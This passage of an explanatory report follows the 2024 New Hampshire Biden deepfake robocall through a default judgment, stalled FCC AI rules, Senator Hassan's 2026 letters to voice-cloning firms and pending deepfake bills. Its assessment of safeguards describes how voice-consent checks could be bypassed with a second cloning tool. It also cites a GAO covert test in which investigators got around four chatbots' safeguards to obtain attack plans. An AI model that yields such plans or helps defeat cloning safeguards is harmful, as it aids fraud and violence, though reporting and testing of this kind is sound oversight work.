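The companies settled. Kramer did not defend himself, so in November 2025 the court ruled for the plaintiffs by default. It awarded the three voters $7,500 each, $22,500 in all, and issued an injunction against him. The judgment is a weak precedent for using the Voting Rights Act against deepfakes because Kramer did not contest the case.

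The sum is tiny next to the FCC's $6 million, but it is legally more solid because it is a court judgment. The voters can use the ordinary methods of collecting a debt without waiting for the Justice Department, though Kramer's refusal to pay may make that more trouble than $7,500 is worth. The injunction applies whether or not he pays, and a court can hold him in contempt if he violates it.

### The FCC's proposed AI rules

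The FCC also tried to write new rules in 2024. It adopted one proposal for public comment in August and published it in September as *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024). The proposal would make callers disclose their use of AI, and those using an AI-generated voice would have to say so at the start of the call, as Rosenworcel explained when the agency fined Kramer.

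The other proposal covered political ads on television and radio and brought the FCC into conflict with the FEC, the agency that New Hampshire's delegation had suggested it work with. After Rosenworcel announced the plan in May, the FEC's Republican chairman, Sean Cooksey, warned her that parts of it fell under his agency's sole authority and would "sow chaos among political campaigns", according to ABC News' *FCC pursues new rules for AI in political ads*.

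The FCC put the plan out for comment in July on a party-line vote, with Carr opposed. He argued that the agency could require advertisers to disclose only who had paid for an advertisement, and he said that autumn that he saw no way for the rules to take effect before the election, Broadband Breakfast reported. Carr has since become chairman and controls the FCC's agenda.

Neither proposal is known to have become a rule, and the FCC does not seem to have formally withdrawn either. The one on advertisements seems very unlikely to be adopted while Carr is in charge. The one on calls faces less obvious opposition, but it would mostly affect callers who already obey the law. Kramer, who disguised his calls with someone else's phone number, would have been very unlikely to start his message by disclosing that the voice was fake. A House bill to require disclosure when a robocall uses AI to imitate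 a human was still pending in May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

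## What did Hassan draw from the episode?

Hassan is known to have stated only one general lesson from the robocall. On April 16, 2026, she wrote to four companies that sell voice-cloning tools: ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED. The Joint Economic Committee (2026) published the letters, which are mainly about financial scams. Each has the same short paragraph on the robocall, in which Hassan wrote that the technology had "created alarming new avenues for political interference and disinformation". She proposed nothing to deal with that danger in particular. She does not seem to have linked her other recent work on AI to the robocall, though much of it could be connected.

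### The robocall in the April 2026 letters

Hassan borrowed NBC News's description of the robocall as the first known malicious use of an AI deepfake in an American political campaign. She added that the person who carried out the calls "later faced criminal charges and a $6 million fine".

Hassan did not mention that a jury had acquitted Kramer or that the fine was unpaid. Her source was an Associated Press article from May 2024, when the FCC had only proposed the fine. The omission weakens her case, because one of the best reasons to ask more of the toolmakers is that punishing callers afterwards often fails, as it did with Kramer. An executive who knew the episode only from her letter would probably think the law had worked.

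Hassan also did not mention that ElevenLabs' software had made the Biden voice, even in her letter to ElevenLabs. She asked all four companies much the same questions about their current practices, and did not ask ElevenLabs what it had changed after the robocall.

The Joint Economic Committee press release about the letters does not mention the robocall. It mentions impersonation of elected officials only as a method that scammers use.

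### The evidence about scams

Hassan's evidence included phone scams against New Hampshire families. In June 2025, a court sentenced a New York man to prison for his part in a scam that took about $20,000 from three families. The callers had convinced the victims that a relative needed bail money. One victim recalled "my son's voice full of terror". In 2024, police in Merrimack County investigated dozens of reports of similar calls, which had fooled at least two residents.

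These cases are good evidence of harm but weaker evidence that the callers used AI to clone voices. That claim comes from victims and police, and a frightened parent may mistake a stranger's voice for a son's.

The press release adds that people reported losing $893 million to AI-related scams in 2025, according to the FBI. That figure covers every kind of AI, so the share due to voice cloning is unknown. It is about 5 percent of the nearly $18 billion in cyberfraud losses that Americans reported to the FBI that year, according to ABC News' *Cyberscams bilk Americans out of billions and few get money back* (2026). Actual losses to AI-related scams could be much higher, since many victims do not report scams and others may not realise that a voice was fake. Hassan cited research by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid, who found in 2025 that people are bad at detecting cloned voices.

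She also cited a forecast from the consulting firm Deloitte that generative AI could enable up to $40 billion a year in US fraud losses by 2027. That is about 45 times the FBI's figure for 2025, so it is best treated as an upper limit.

The strongest support for her argument came from two outside investigations, because they examined what the companies actually do. In 2024 the news outlet Proof found that most of the eight voice-cloning platforms it reviewed made little or no attempt to check that the person being copied had agreed. In March 2025 the advocacy group Consumer Reports published an assessment of six products. Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny* lists ElevenLabs, LOVO and Speechify among the six companies. Most of the products had no technical means of stopping someone from cloning a voice without permission and only required users to declare that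 they had the right to do it.

### From regulators to toolmakers

In February 2024, Hassan and her colleagues wrote to two regulators but asked nothing of the company whose tool produced the fake voice. Two years later, she told companies that make voice-cloning tools that they were "on the frontlines" of protecting Americans from fraud and could do more to prevent misuse.

In July 2025, the Democrats on the Joint Economic Committee (2025) launched an inquiry into financial scams that was to cover both government and business. One of its stated subjects was what companies should do to keep fraudsters from exploiting their AI. The inquiry is a simpler explanation for where Hassan applied pressure than the acquittal and the unpaid fine, and she has not said that they changed her mind.

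That inquiry covered many groups besides the voice-cloning companies. In December 2025, Hassan and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, wrote to leading AI developers about scams, including calls that use cloned voices (Hassan and Hawley, 2025). The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (The Washington Times, 2025). In May 2026, she and the committee's Republican chairman questioned AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile, according to PBS's *As losses from scams surge, Congress asks telecoms to do more*. They noted in their letters that Americans had received nearly 52.5 billion robocalls in 2025, according to the Joint Economic Committee.

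Hassan began pressing companies but also continued to press federal agencies. That December, the Joint Economic Committee's leaders from both parties asked agencies what they were doing about overseas scam networks (Joint Economic Committee, 2025).

### Would the safeguards have stopped the Biden recording?

Hassan asked each company ten main questions, most with several parts. Some of the safeguards she asked about would probably have stopped the Biden recording, while others apply only to financial fraud.

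Consent checks are the most broadly useful safeguard. In the weakest kind, the user only declares that they have consent. Paul Carpenter, the magician who made the recording, could have done so honestly if he really thought his work was authorised. A stricter system makes the speaker read a set text aloud in real time and compares that voice with the sample to be cloned. Biden would not have read a script for Carpenter, so this check would have blocked an ordinary attempt.

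A determined user might still get past voice verification by having a second AI tool read the text in the stolen voice. Hassan cited security researchers at NCC Group who found that people with limited skills and money can now convert their speech into someone else's voice as they talk. She therefore asked how the companies make sure the audio they use for verification is authentic.

She also asked whether the companies require recordings that are not public. That would help protect a president, whose speeches are online, more than a private person, whom a scammer can phone and record. The security firm McAfee estimates that about three seconds of speech is enough to make a clone (Axios, *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers*, 2026).

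Another safeguard is to block the voices of particular public figures, which ElevenLabs calls "no-go voices". In principle, software can compare an uploaded sample with stored examples of those voices and refuse a close match. Of the safeguards Hassan asked about, this one best fits the Biden robocall. She asked how many attempts ElevenLabs had detected, how many it had stopped in time, and what share it thought it caught. The last figure would be hard to trust, because a company can count only the failures it later discovers. Blocking also protects only the people on the list. A president will be on it, but a candidate for the state legislature may not be, and private individuals, such as a grandson in New Hampshire, won't be.

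Hassan's question about scam phrases has little to do with elections. A filter for those phrases might catch an urgent request for bail money, but Kramer's script asked people to save their vote. A company would need a separate filter for false voting advice, and Hassan did not ask about one.

She also asked whether the companies can recognise audio from their own tools, and whether they mark it. An audio watermark is a signal that software can detect but people cannot hear. It can help investigators identify the tool used to make a fake, though it does not prevent anyone from making one. If the company has kept its records, they may then lead to the account. Phone lines carry only a narrow range of sound, which could damage a watermark, and a company's detector may not work on recordings made with a rival's software.

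Hassan cited Consumer Reports' view that companies should, at a minimum, check both the speaker's consent and the customer's identity. She asked about consent in detail but, surprisingly, never directly asked whether the companies verify who their customers are. The closest she came was asking how they keep banned users from returning. Voice-cloning companies that rely on a user's declaration take much the same risk that Lingo took in relying on its customer's form.

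An ElevenLabs spokesperson told Axios that the company had "a comprehensive set of safeguards", including blocks on cloning celebrities and public figures, and automated and human reviews to find violations. The company gave none of the numbers Hassan had requested. The other three companies did not immediately respond to Axios, which noted that nobody had accused any of the four of wrongdoing. No fuller reply from any of them is known.

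Hassan set no deadline in the letters, and as the senior Democrat on a committee with a Republican chairman, she could not on her own force the companies to answer. Such letters can still have some effect. In October 2026 she published the results of a year-long investigation into romance scams on Match Group's dating apps. The company introduced and expanded protections during the investigation, according to the Joint Economic Committee (2026).

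### Bills on election deepfakes

Hassan did not endorse any bill in the April letters. The most relevant bill is the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, introduced with other senators in September 2023. It would ban materially deceptive AI-generated audio, images and video of federal candidates, and would apply to a robocall like Kramer's, according to CBS News' *Senators push federal commission to help defend voters from artificial intelligence disinformation*. Biden was running for president even though he had not entered the New Hampshire primary, so the argument Kramer's lawyers made about Biden's candidacy would probably have been weaker under this bill.

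The bill had not passed the Senate when CBS News reported on it in early 2024, and it is not known to have become law since. Hassan did not give her view of it in her letters to the companies, and her general concern about deepfakes is not enough to infer one.

The main objection is that the bill would let the government punish political speech for being false. The First Amendment protects many false statements, and campaigns have always quoted opponents unfairly and mocked them. Candidates could also threaten lawsuits to suppress satire or embarrassing material. The sponsors answer that the ban covers only material deception and exempts parody, satire and news coverage. This partly meets the objection, but courts would still have to decide what counts as satire, possibly in the last days of a campaign.

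The New Hampshire robocall is an easy case in this debate because it gave people false advice about voting. Public Citizen pointed out in May 2024 that almost every state already bans deceiving people into not voting. The bill matters more for harder cases, such as a fake recording of a candidate insulting voters. States have moved faster than Congress. Eighteen had passed laws on political deepfakes by that May, and Public Citizen has since put the number at half of all states.

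Congress is also considering the AI Fraud Accountability Act, which Republican Tim Sheehy and Democrat Lisa Blunt Rochester introduced in the Senate in March 2026. It would make it a crime to use a digital impersonation to cheat someone out of money, documents or anything of value, with up to three years in prison. Biometric Update called the bill and Hassan's letters complementary, because Congress could learn from her questions whether voluntary safeguards are working. But the bill would not clearly cover the Biden robocall. Kramer was not after money, so prosecutors would have to persuade a court that a vote is a thing of value and that he meant to obtain it.

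### The scam report and the planned hearings

On October 27, 2026, Hassan and Representative Don Beyer, the committee's senior House Democrat, released a report that found the federal response to scams fragmented. The FBI told the committee that it had returned $336 million to victims in 2025, according to ABC News. That is a small fraction of the losses reported to the FBI that year.

The report urged Congress to require a single federal strategy and create one place for victims to report scams and get help. Hassan and Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, had proposed a website for this in June, since scam reports now go to 13 agencies, according to LeadingAge, an association of aged-care providers. The committee's summary and ABC News's account of the report are about money and do not mention election deepfakes.

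Elections did not come up in Hassan's interview about the report either, but the interviewer asked only about scams. In Marketplace's *Could federal agencies and private firms do more to prevent scams?* (2026), she said that AI had "supercharged" scams and that Americans had lost $260 billion to them in the last year. That is far more than the total reported to the FBI, so it is presumably an estimate that includes unreported losses.

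Hassan will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027. She plans to devote one of her first hearings to AI risks and ways to improve safety, according to Mascaro's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). Her plan followed a study she had requested from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. In that study, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), investigators described getting around the safeguards of four leading chatbots and obtaining information that could help someone carry out an attack.

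Hassan gave the danger of a major attack as the reason for the hearing, and Mascaro's article does not mention elections. She could still include them, because her committee oversees the Department of Homeland Security and therefore CISA, the agency that Shaheen asked in 2024 to help counter AI-made misinformation. The GAO's method would also work better for voice cloning than another round of letters. Investigators could try to clone a politician's voice on each of the four services and see which ones allow it, though Hassan is not known to have asked for such a test.
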